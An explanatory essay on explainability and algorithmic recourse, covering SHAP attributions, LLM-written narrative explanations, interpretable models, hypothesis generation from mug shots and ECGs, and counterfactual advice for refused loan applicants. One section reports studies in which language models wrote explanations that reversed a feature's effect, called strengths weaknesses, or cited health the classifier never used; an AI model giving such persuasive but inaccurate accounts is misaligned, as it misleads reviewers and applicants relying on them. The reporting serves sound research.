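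Correlation can also push an important reason down the list. If the lender recorded missed payments in two identical columns, each weighted −0.25, both would get −0.25 and rank below income at −0.4. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this kind of problem by treating balance, limit and utilisation as a single block, since any two determine the third.

### Attributions are not causes

An attribution of −1.2 for card use depends on the lender's formula and the chosen reference, and doesn't measure how much card debt endangers repayment. If the applicant cleared her card with a loan from her sister, her score would rise by 2.1, to well above the threshold, but she would owe as much as before. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. Attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and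 researchers rarely state those assumptions.

A feature with a large SHAP attribution may also add little information about the risk. Sudjianto and Burakov separately measure how much a feature changes the odds of default once the lender knows everything else. In their illustration, applicants with the same remaining record default 10% of the time, and this applicant's card data raise the figure to 20%. The odds therefore rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. If her payment history already reflects most of her financial stress, the factor could be close to 1 even though card use accounts for much of the gap in her score. A reviewer who wants to know whether she will repay needs this factor rather than the SHAP attribution.

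### Written explanations

Readers respond well to the prose that language models write from SHAP values. In a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, reviewed in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), general readers found such text more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases, and their understanding of the model's reasoning tended to improve greatly. In medicine, *NEURON* (2026) reports that written explanations scored 0.807 on criteria such as whether they made sense of the case, compared with 0.558 for raw SHAP values. However, in Marusich and colleagues' own experiment, the text made no meaningful difference to the accuracy of people's decisions.

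Part of the gain comes from context. The prompt that Van den Bulck and colleagues used also contains the averages among accepted applicants, so the text can compare an applicant's loan with a typical one. The rest comes from connecting the facts into a story. SHAP values show that a feature lowered a score but not why that would make sense, so the language model supplies a plausible reason that isn't in the table.

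This goes wrong when the classifier has learned something unexpected. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o-mini's explanations reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, citing a link between longer experience and stability and commitment. Because more women than men had short careers, the explanations gave the correct direction of the most important feature's effect for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

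The selection of features can also leave a language model with no true reasons to give for an unfavourable prediction. Van den Bulck and colleagues ranked attributions by size and ignored their direction. For a third of the students the classifier flagged as likely to fail, the three largest attributions were all favourable. Two of the five language models then described strengths as weaknesses, and students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

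Some texts give reasons that the classifier could not have used. The researchers stated in the prompt that the classifier had not used the students' health, but GPT-4o-mini still mentioned health for 28% of the students in poor health, and nearly half of those mentions presented it as affecting the outcome. When the researchers removed health from the prompt, the mentions almost stopped.

Better language models make far fewer of these errors, and automatic checks can catch many of the rest. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the finished text, and a program compares them with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches. The check doesn't cover the text's explanation of how the features are connected, and a text can pass even when the table itself credits a feature the classifier ignores.

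Images leave more room for invention. An attribution for an image is usually a heat map of the regions that mattered, and Rudin shows a photograph of a dog whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Such a map doesn't show how the classifier used those regions, so a language model that turns it into a sentence about the dog's fur is adding a detail the map doesn't contain. A language model can also write about an X-ray without any map, but the features it describes may not be the ones the classifier used. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that readable and persuasive explanations of this kind can give people unjustified confidence in a prediction. One way to test a written reason is to edit the feature it mentions out of the image and see whether the classifier's score changes.

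### Using a readable model instead

Rudin would avoid these problems by using classifiers that people can read. She argues that an explanation method that agrees with the classifier 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and a reviewer who can't tell which explanations are wrong has no reason to trust any of them. A strange explanation may also mean that either the classifier or the explanation is wrong, so there are two models to troubleshoot. Rudin and colleagues repeat this objection in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021).

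She supports her view that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones with an example from New York City's electrical grid. When she helped to predict failures there, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

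Recent comparisons mostly support her on data that fit in a spreadsheet. The main competitors to opaque models are additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes one additive model, the explainable boosting machine, as about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, a leading opaque method. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports comparable performance for an additive version of a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive on spreadsheet data, particularly small datasets, but weaker when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features.

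Selbæk and Hammer compared opaque, additive and linear models on eight classification datasets, including heart disease, diabetes and spam. They measured how often a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The opaque models averaged 91.7%, an additive model 90.0% and a plain linear model 88.3%. Whether a 1.7-point advantage over the additive model justifies using an opaque one depends on the consequences of the mistakes. None of the eight datasets concerns credit, and the gap on any one dataset could be larger than the average, so a lender would have to run the comparison on its own data.

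The same experiment sharpens Rudin's argument. When Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt predictions from SHAP values alone, they reached 89.5%, almost the same as the additive model. The opaque models did better than the additive one because they captured interactions between features, which single-feature curves can't show. An organisation that uses an opaque model and explains it feature by feature gets slightly better predictions, but its explanations omit the interactions responsible for the improvement.

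In defense of explanation methods, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a linear model with hundreds of important features is no easier to understand than an opaque one, and that a method that works on any classifier lets people compare competing models on equal terms. Many people also have no say in the choice of model. A hospital that licenses a diagnostic tool, or a journalist investigating a lender, has to query whatever model is there. Rudin would reply that the hospital shouldn't license an opaque tool for high-stakes decisions. That is reasonable where a readable model performs as well, but it doesn't help the journalist.

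A readable model also solves only some of the problems. It removes the errors that come from estimating what the classifier does, and it lets a reviewer check the arithmetic, but someone still has to choose the comparison. The lender's formula has three terms, all visible, and the applicant's main reason still changes depending on whom she is compared with. The formula's weights also don't represent causes.

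## Using a classifier's predictions to find patterns experts had not named

Explanations of a loan decision use features that already have names, such as card use, but a photograph or heart trace contains only thousands of pixels or voltage readings. If a model can predict an outcome from these in new cases, the data must contain a pattern, even if nobody can say what it is. In a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues, for example, a model predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians did, but the researchers couldn't identify the defects responsible.

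Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, set out a procedure for putting such a pattern into words:

1. Predict: train a model on the raw data and check that it works on new cases.
2. Contrast: make pairs of cases that differ as little as possible except in what changes the prediction.
3. Name: ask people from outside the research team what differs within the pairs.
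4. Measure: have other people rate real cases for the named trait.
5. Test: check whether the ratings go with the outcome in cases the model never trained on.

### Judges and mug shots

Within a day or two of an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan studied arrests from 2017 to early 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained their models on 22,696 cases and reported results on another 9,604, in which judges jailed 23.3% of defendants. They left another 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted the paper.

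One model predicted whether judges would jail a defendant from the charge, prior record, age and gender, while a neural network used only the mug shot. Together they ranked a jailed defendant above a released one 78.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The mug shot alone achieved 62.5%, so by this measure it accounts for (62.5 − 50) / (78 − 50), or 45%, of the predictive signal. It accounts for 27% of the variation the models explained. Both are shares of a small total, because the two models together explained only 11% of the variation in judges' decisions. Still, judges jailed the quarter of defendants the neural network rated most likely to be jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it rated least likely, compared with a gap of 4.8 points between violent and non-violent charges.

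Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether the network had only picked up what researchers already knew about faces. They collected ratings of skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants, matched on gender, race and age, a judge had jailed. The guesses, 51.4% of which were correct, served as a measure of anything else people notice but can't describe. These factors, together with age, gender and race, explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. Controlling for them reduced the coefficient linking the predictions to judges' decisions only from 0.70 to 0.62, so most of what the network had picked up was something other than these factors.

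### Altering a face to find the difference

Heat maps did not help identify the pattern. When Ludwig and Mullainathan made one for a model that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face, since nearly every part of a face changes with age. Comparing real mug shots doesn't work well either. If faces had 100 yes-or-no traits, each present in half of all faces, and only one influenced judges, two random faces would differ on about 50 traits, making it hard to tell which one mattered.

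The researchers therefore made artificial pairs of faces. They trained a second network to generate realistic mug shots, then used it to change an artificial face in small steps that raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail. Changing the pixels directly would also have changed the prediction, but the result would no longer have looked like a face. In one pair, the predicted chance of jail is 13% for one face and 41% for the other.

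Ludwig and Mullainathan first tried the method on age. Participants picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. Next, 54 people guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of jail, and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy started at little better than chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them said the faces differed in how well-groomed the person looked. Ludwig and Mullainathan had outsiders name the differences because they might have read their own ideas into the images.

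To find another trait, they paired each jailed defendant with an equally well-groomed defendant who had been released, then trained a new model on these pairs so that it couldn't use grooming. This time about 22% of participants' comments described a heavy or full face.

### Testing the two traits

Other participants then rated the real mug shots for both traits on nine-point scales.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
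|---|---|---|
| Jailing rate, top quarter compared with bottom quarter | 5.5 points lower | 7 points lower |
| Change in jailing rate per rating point | −2.0 points | −2.3 points |
| The same, controlling for known features and the other trait | −1.0 point | −2.2 points |

The evidence is stronger for heavy-facedness than for grooming. Adding the controls hardly changes the association between heavy-facedness and judges' decisions, but it halves the association for grooming, which is then significant only at the 10% level. The main findings were similar in the 19,009 untouched cases.

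Neither trait was common knowledge among practitioners. When the researchers asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base their decisions on, the only aspect of appearance anyone mentioned was race. Yet these practitioners guessed judges' decisions from mug shots about as accurately as the network did. Their guesses and the network's predictions together explained about twice as much of the variation in decisions as either did alone, so the practitioners must have been relying largely on different cues from the network.

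### Heart traces, case notes and other text

Researchers can apply the same procedure to outcomes that nobody decides. *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning* (Obermeyer, 2026) used a neural network to predict sudden cardiac death within a year from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. According to Scientific American, the data covered more than 440,000 recordings from roughly 180,000 patients in Sweden, matched to death certificates, and the network placed about 2.2% of patients in a high-risk group. The researchers then altered recordings to change the prediction, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan had altered faces. They found a previously undescribed slurring at the end of the R wave, the tall spike in each heartbeat, in one of the standard views of the heart. Patient Care Online (2026) cautions that the finding should not change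 practice yet, because it needs prospective studies and randomised trials.

*The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) reviews this and similar work. A 2026 study by Baron and colleagues used the case notes of child protection investigators to examine what separates the best investigators from the rest. Other researchers have applied such methods to teaching, medical notes and open-ended survey answers.

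With text, software can do most of the naming. Researchers can give a language model two groups of texts and ask how they differ. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that turns the numbers representing a text into a long list of features, only a few of which are active in any one text. They then select the features that predict the outcome, and a language model names each one after reading texts in which it is active. A language model can also rate every text for the named trait, so testing hundreds of candidate patterns takes little work.

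### Lucky patterns and wrong names

Testing that many candidates will turn up patterns that aren't real. If a researcher tests 200 irrelevant traits at the usual 5% level, about ten will pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each trait must pass at 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. Real but weak patterns will then often fail. A researcher can avoid much of that loss by using one part of the data to choose a few candidates and testing only those on the rest.

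Dell and Rambachan argue that it doesn't matter where a hypothesis came from if the search for it never used the held-out cases. An expert's hunch and a language model's suggestion can then be tested in the same way. The test becomes less reliable each time researchers look at the held-out cases and revise their work, which is why Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside a group of cases that they didn't look at until the end.

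A trait can pass the test and still be misnamed. Participants who compared the altered faces often used words such as "shaved", "moustache" and "scruffy", so "well-groomed" may be largely about facial hair. Raters also disagreed a great deal about who was well-groomed, with a correlation of only 0.14 between two people's scores for the same face. The researchers averaged about eleven scores per face for the 9,604 cases, which makes the measure more reliable.

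Heavy-facedness still predicted judges' decisions after the researchers controlled for the network's prediction, so it can't simply be a name for what the network had picked up. Together, the two traits and all the known features explained only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. The rest could be noise or unnamed patterns. Because people have to supply the names, the procedure cannot find a pattern for which they have no concept.

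### Magistrates whose decisions fit a short formula

Sometimes a readable model is enough to reveal how officials decide. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates decide whether to release a defendant on a personal bond or require a secured bond with a cash amount. One of the researchers, Rudin, argues for readable models over opaque ones.

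For each magistrate, researchers found all the small decision trees that came close to the best achievable accuracy. They set aside the decisions that all these trees got wrong, which were 2% to 33% of a magistrate's cases. A tree with at most five levels of questions, about matters such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations, reproduced 75% to 100% of the remaining decisions.

These figures overstate the trees' accuracy because they leave out the cases that every good tree got wrong. With all cases included, the best trees were between 60% and 99% accurate, depending on the magistrate. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would be right most of the time.

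The comparison between magistrates is more useful. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues report that two of the magistrates disagree in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The court's data already includes age, so the chief judge could raise this with the two magistrates right away. Ludwig and Mullainathan expect their procedure to add little when all the inputs have clear meanings.

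The Texas findings don't rule out that defendants' appearance influenced magistrates, because the data contained no photographs. The researchers checked a sample of the decisions that no good tree could reproduce, and traced every decision in the sample to errors in the data, charges in other counties or details specific to the case. But they relied on hearing records and charging documents, and a magistrate swayed by a defendant's face probably wouldn't say so at the hearing.

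### Acting on a pattern

Whether a pattern needs to be causal depends on how someone wants to use it. If the slurred R wave reliably marks patients at risk of cardiac arrest, a cardiologist could use it as a cheap additional measurement for deciding whom to examine more closely, even if it doesn't cause the arrest.

Changing how people work to match a pattern requires evidence that the pattern causes better results. Suppose the best child protection investigators turned out to write more about a child's relatives. Training everyone to do the same would help only if the habit improves investigations, and the best investigators may simply have more time for each case. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (Sato, 2025) gives the example that, of two similar academic papers, the one with a colon in its title is more likely to have more citations, but an author shouldn't expect to gain citations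 by adding a colon.

To correct a bias, a court has to know both that a trait sways judges and that they are wrong to let it. Ludwig and Mullainathan considered whether judges use the face only as a sign of risk. If so, a one-unit difference in the network's prediction should go with a difference of 1.14 in rearrest risk, but among released defendants the figure was 0.61. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done, but the link would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among released defendants to make up the difference. The researchers tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake. That seems reasonable, though rearrest is an imperfect measure of risk because it also depends on whom the police choose to arrest.

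To test whether grooming and heaviness themselves sway people, the researchers ran an experiment with artificial faces. They randomly varied one of the two traits, paired the faces with random criminal records, and asked participants which defendant they would jail. Participants more often chose the less well-groomed or thinner-faced one. The effect of grooming was as large as that of raising a defendant's predicted rearrest risk by 4 percentile points, and the effect of heaviness was as large as that of raising it by 6. This shows that appearance can sway people playing the judge, but real judges may behave differently.

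Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest testing real judges by varying the size of the screen on which defendants appear in video hearings, or by changing defendants' grooming beforehand. Public defenders could help clients shave and tidy up before hearings without waiting for the results, because doing so costs very little and is unlikely to do harm.

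## Computing changes that would reverse a decision

A refused loan applicant can change the features in her file in the hope of reversing the decision, much as a defendant might shave before a hearing to influence the judge. To do this, she needs to know which changes would work.

The applicant in the loan example has an income of 40,000, uses 70% of her card limit and has missed one payment. Her score is −1.0 and she needs 0.

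| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Card use from 70% to 36% | +0.02 | Approved |
| Income from 40,000 to 65,000 | 0 | Approved |
| Income to 50,000 and card use to 50% | 0 | Approved |
| Missed payment deleted | −0.5 | Refused |

With three features, anyone can find these by hand. With seventeen features and a random forest, a program has to search for them.

### Searching for the nearest approved case

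Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search as an optimisation problem. Where training adjusts a classifier's weights, the analyst now keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the person's record instead, looking for the record x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the actual record, x′ is the changed record, f is the score, y′ is the target score and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises distance from the actual record. The program finds the best x′ for a small λ, then increases λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random records because a search can get stuck in a local minimum, and the different results give the person more than one option.

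The distance they recommend adds up the changes in all features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values from the median. Suppose it is 10,000 for income, 20 points for card use and 1 for missed payments. Reaching a score of 0 through card use alone takes a drop of 33.3 points, a distance of 1.67. Income alone has a distance of 2.5, and the mixed change in the table has a distance of 2, so the search chooses card use. It stops at a card use of 39.4% when λ = 10 and 36.9% when λ = 100, and approaches 36.7% as λ grows. If incomes varied twice as much among applicants, the income change would have a distance of 1.25 and the search would choose it instead, even though a raise would be no easier for this applicant to get.

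Measuring distance as a sum of absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to describe. Squared differences spread the change across all the features. With squared differences and no scaling, the nearest approved record for the applicant has an income of 40,158, card use of 69.9% and −0.98 missed payments. The count is negative because one missed payment moves the score far more than one percentage point of card use or one thousand in income, and the calculation doesn't rule out negative counts.

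Wachter and colleagues took a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, and searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 or 1, the search always changed black students' race to white, and it raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. Scaling the features brought the grades back into a normal range, but the search still changed black students' race. This is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race, but it is useless as advice. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it gives only one of many ways to change the prediction.

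### Restricting the search to permitted actions

Ustun and colleagues search over actions instead of records:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a in A(x)

The action set A(x) contains every change open to a person with record x. It excludes impossible changes, such as becoming younger, losing a degree or holding half a credit card. For a linear classifier, a standard solver either finds the easiest action that would reverse the decision or proves that none exists. In tests, this took less than a tenth of a second.

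The loan example shows how to prove that no feasible change would reverse a decision. Another applicant has an income of 30,000, card use of 40% and three missed payments. If she can raise her income to 35,000 at most and can't change her payment history, then even with card use at 0% her score would be 1.4 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.1, so nothing she can do will get her the loan. When a search like Wachter's finds no solution, one may still exist where the program didn't look. The proof, however, depends on the limits the analyst sets. If the applicant's income could reach 37,500, she could get the loan.

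Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't extend to non-linear classifiers. An analyst could fit a linear model around the case, as LIME does, and might find changes that work, but couldn't rule out others. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) lists methods that translate a random forest's trees into constraints or logical formulas for a solver. The solver can then find the smallest change that reverses the decision, or prove that none does, but it needs the trees themselves and not just their predictions.

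Percentiles give a common scale for comparing how hard different changes are. One measure scores an action by the largest number of percentiles it moves any feature. Another treats changes as harder for people near the top, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as more than six times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th. Both assume that equal percentile moves in different features are equally hard unless an expert adjusts them. To list several options, the solver finds the easiest action, rules out that combination of features and searches again.

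The same tool can show how much recourse a classifier gives a whole population. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, some with more features than others. Test error hardly changed between models, but the ones with few features left some people with no recourse, and everyone else had to move some feature by a median of 39 percentiles, up from 20. The main obstacle was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, which could be removed by recording only recent defaults. In another test, they left people under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult who was refused then had to move some feature by 66 percentiles, compared with 14 when the training data included young people. Much of a person's recourse therefore depends on choices that developers make before the person applies.

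### Features that can change the decision

A letter that lists the missed payment gives the applicant a true reason but no way out. Cheon and colleagues propose a responsiveness score, which is the proportion of permitted changes to a single feature that would reverse the decision:

responsiveness of feature j = approved records reachable by changing j / all records reachable by changing j

Suppose the applicant can lower her card use to any whole percentage from 69 to 0, and raise her income in steps of 1,000, up to 80,000. The lender would approve her at 37 of the 70 possible values for card use (0 to 36%), which gives card use a score of 0.53, and at 16 of the 40 for income (65,000 to 80,000), which gives income a score of 0.40. Missed payments have a score of 0. If her income could reach only 60,000, its score would also be 0.

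The program needs only the classifier's prediction for each reachable record, so it works with any classifier. When there are too many records to list, the program takes a random sample of them. It can also include changes that must happen together, such as a longer account history and a higher age.

Cheon and colleagues tested this on three public lending datasets. The table gives their results for people refused by a logistic regression, a kind of linear classifier. The last column covers explanations that list the four features with the highest SHAP scores.

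| Dataset | No recourse | One feature is enough | Two or more needed | SHAP lists with no responsive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% | 77.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% | 46.8% |

Dropping features that applicants cannot change, such as age, from the SHAP lists reduced the share of useless lists on HELOC only from 77.3% to 70.3%, because some features that can in principle be changed still make no difference to the decision. With XGBoost in place of logistic regression, 53.1% of refused HELOC applicants had no recourse. The true figures are probably worse, since the researchers imposed only indisputable limits on how features could change and ignored, for example, how much more a person could realistically earn.

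Lists built from responsiveness scores contain only responsive features, but they offer nothing to people who need to change two features at once. For people with no recourse at all, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators. The alert is a good idea, but these people should still receive the reasons. They may be able to show that the data are wrong, and US lenders have to disclose their actual reasons anyway. A list of responsive features is better as an addition to the reasons than as a replacement.

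Even a responsive feature can mislead applicants if the list doesn't say how far to change it. One applicant in the tests was using 99% of her available credit. The XGBoost model would approve her below 50.4% and also between 65.1% and 67.7%, so she would be approved if she cut her use to 66% but denied if she cut it further to 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. Telling this applicant to earn less would be accurate, but a lender that finds such a result should repair the model before sending any letters.

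### Acting in the world

So far, each feature has changed on its own, but in practice a change in one often changes others. Suppose every extra thousand of income also lets the applicant lower her card use by one point. Each thousand then adds 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 to her score, so a raise of 15,000 is enough, rather than 25,000. With an income of 55,000 and card use of 55%, she scores +0.05.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a bank that lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches 225,000. A person with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 falls short by 25,000. If only the salary changes, it has to rise to 100,000. But if the person saves 30% of their salary, a rise to 85,000 is enough, because the extra 10,000 in salary also adds 3,000 to the balance, which adds 15,000 to the total.

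Side effects can also cancel out the benefit. If the loan applicant could earn more only by commuting, and charged the travel to her card, each extra thousand in income might raise her card use by one percentage point. The recommended raise of 25,000 would then take her to an income of 65,000, card use of 95% and a score of −0.75. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the features named in a counterfactual is certain to produce the expected record only if those features don't affect any others.

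They therefore search for the cheapest set of actions A whose eventual result the classifier approves:

minimise cost(A; x), subject to f(x after A) = approve

Working out "x after A" requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on the others. In the example where income reduces card use, the equation would be

card use = U − income in thousands

U stands for everything else that affects this person's card use. The applicant's record gives U = 70 + 40 = 110. To predict the effect of a raise, the analyst sets income to 55, keeps U at 110 and gets card use of 55%. If the applicant instead pays off part of the card, her payment determines card use in place of the equation, and her income stays the same.

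The equations are hard to get right. Karimi and colleagues assume a complete causal model with no hidden common causes, which a lender is unlikely to have. In the lender's files, people with higher incomes may use less of their card limit simply because they are older. Karimi and colleagues point out in their survey that no amount of such observational data can identify the causal model on its own. They also found that the great majority of methods published by then computed a profile that would succeed, but not the actions that would lead to it.

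A wrong equation can harm the person who relies on it. If each extra thousand in income lowers card use by only half a point, the applicant who gets a raise of 15,000 will score −0.175 and still be short of the threshold. She would have needed a raise of 19,000. A lender that is confident higher income doesn't increase card use, but is unsure how much it reduces card use, could quote the full 25,000, which may be more than she needs but will work.

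### Personal limits and preferences

Two applicants with identical files may need different advice, because one can take extra shifts while the other looks after a parent and can only cut spending. A general rule can prevent the system from advising anyone to be younger, but it can't account for limits that only the applicant knows about, such as being unable to work on Saturdays.

The simplest way to learn people's preferences is to ask which features they would rather change, but their answers may not match what they would choose from actual options. *HARE* (Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person with an income of 100 and a credit score of 20 who says they prefer to change their income. A program could follow this preference strictly and recommend an income of 150. An income of 110 and a credit score of 25 would also reverse the decision, and the person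 might well prefer that option once they saw it.

HARE asks people to compare complete options instead:

1. An existing method finds one change that would reverse the decision.
2. The program generates varied alternatives around it and moves each as close to the person's current record as the classifier allows.
3. The person chooses between two alternatives, then between the winner and the next, until one is left.
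4. The program generates new alternatives around the winner and repeats the process.

The person can stop as soon as an option is acceptable. In the standard version, they answer 30 questions over five rounds, while an earlier method, HIP-CORE, needed more than 300 numerical ratings.

Kancheti and colleagues tested HARE on simulated people, each of whom had a hidden ideal solution and always chose the option closer to it. In one test, on census data with a neural network, asking questions reduced the average distance between the final recommendation and the ideal from 0.93 to 0.58. When the program ignored the answers and picked options at random, the distance was 1.01, so the improvement came from the answers. Improvement largely levelled off after about 30 questions. The experiment shows that the search can use consistent answers, but real applicants may not give them, because people tire,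 contradict themselves and may not have a fixed ideal.

### From feature changes to real actions

A target such as "card use of 36%" leaves the applicant to work out how to reach it. Other targets are even harder to act on. *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces* (Naggita, Walter and Blum, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a healthier waist-to-hip ratio and is told to reduce calcium from 309 to 113 milligrams, raise fibre from 4.1 to 50.1 grams and change several other nutrients. The paper proposes starting from actions a person can take, such as eating canned tuna or picking up a prescription, and recording in advance what each one costs and how it changes the features.

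For the loan applicant, the list might look like this:

| Action | Effect | Gain in score | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the car and pay down the card | Card use falls by 25 points | 0.75 | 3 |
| Take a weekly extra shift | Income rises by 6,000 | 0.24 | 4 |
| Follow a spending plan | Card use falls by 10 points | 0.30 | 1 |

She needs 1.0. Selling the car and following the spending plan gives 1.05 at a cost of 4, while selling the car and taking the extra shift gives only 0.99 at a cost of 7. A solver can make the same comparison with hundreds of actions when the classifier is linear.

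Some decisions depend on meeting a separate threshold for each feature. In a health check, one prescription might correct both blood pressure and cholesterol, and one diet might correct both weight and vegetable intake. The program then looks for the least burdensome group of actions that together meet every requirement. This is the weighted set cover problem.

Both methods rely on someone knowing the effects of each action. For cases where nobody does, Naggita and colleagues propose training a neural network on past cases in which people received the best available action, such as a school counsellor's successful college recommendations. They report that such networks were accurate on datasets built from health surveys, food tables and artificial data, all of which supplied the best action for each person. Real counsellors' past advice would be less reliable, and a network trained on it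 would learn their mistakes too.

### When the model or the threshold changes

Suppose the applicant spends a year reducing her card use to 36%, and meanwhile the lender raises its threshold from 0 to 0.2. Her score of 0.02 is no longer enough, and she would have needed to reduce her card use to 30%. Retraining the model can have the same effect, and *ElliCE* (2026) notes that banks regularly retrain their models. If the new model subtracts 0.6 for a missed payment instead of 0.5, her score falls to −0.08.

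*ElliCE* addresses this problem by looking for changes that succeed under many models at once. Models with different weights can often fit the same data almost equally well, and researchers call the set of all such models the Rashomon set. *ElliCE* approximates this set with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere around the original weights, and searches for a change that succeeds under every model inside it.

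A simpler calculation shows how much more an applicant must do when the advice has to be robust. Suppose the lender's data are compatible with income weights from 0.038 to 0.042, card-use weights from 0.028 to 0.032 and penalties of 0.45 to 0.55 for a missed payment. The combination least favourable to the applicant gives her a score of 1.52 − 0.55 − 0.032 × card use, so at 30% card use she is approved under any weights in these ranges. She has to pay off another 6% of her card limit to get there, and that effort is wasted if the model never changes. An applicant who could reach 36% but not 30% would get no robust advice at all. The calculation also does not cover a deliberate change of policy, such as a new threshold of 0.5.

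Alternatively, the lender could promise to honour its advice for a year. It would then have to approve some people whom its new model classifies as too risky, but the lender would bear any losses, since it changed the model.

The threshold can also rise because people follow the advice. Suppose a lender can fund 100 of its 1,000 applicants, and 50 of those it refused raise their scores to exactly the old threshold. With 150 people now qualifying for 100 loans, the lender has to raise the threshold, and those 50 are at the bottom of the ranking.

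*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) calculates in advance how far the threshold will move. Its program chooses which refused applicants to advise and what score each should aim for, weighing their effort against the proportion who will succeed. In experiments on real and artificial data, applicants advised this way were significantly more likely to succeed than those given advice based on the old threshold. Separate targets for each person achieved the highest success rates but required more effort. When a low or medium success rate was acceptable, a single higher target for everyone often gave a better balance between success and effort.

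But better targets don't create more loans. At most 100 of the 900 refused applicants can succeed, and each one who does displaces someone else. Jabbari's calculation counts effort and success only among people refused at first, so it leaves out the loss to those displaced. When places are limited, an honest lender would have to write that following the advice improves an applicant's chances but doesn't guarantee a loan.

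### When the score improves but the borrower does not

The applicant could open a second card with the same limit and leave it empty. She would owe as much as before, but her card use would fall from 70% to 35%, and the lender would approve her with a score of +0.05. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta et al., 2026) uses dummy card accounts as an example of gaming, which means improving the prediction without improving the outcome it is meant to predict. If many people do this, card use becomes a poorer guide to default. The lender then retrains its model and gives card use less weight, so an applicant who really has paid down her debt sees a smaller improvement in her score.

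This can happen without bad intentions. If the action set includes getting the second card, a search that minimises effort will recommend that over repaying the debt because it is easier.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, propose recommending only actions that improve the real outcome. They also design the decision system to predict accurately before and after people act, so that a real improvement leads to acceptance. The applicant would then hear about paying down her debt but not about the second card. She loses the easy way to get a loan, and the guarantee holds only if the causal knowledge behind it is correct.

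Avasarala and colleagues design the model and the advice together. They specify separately how each action affects the features and how it affects the true outcome. They then work out how people would respond to a model, retrain it on the changed data, and repeat until retraining no longer changes the model. They prove that this process converges for linear models if people's responses to the model are weak enough. On real and partly artificial credit data, the resulting models gave people less reason to manipulate features that don't affect the outcome.

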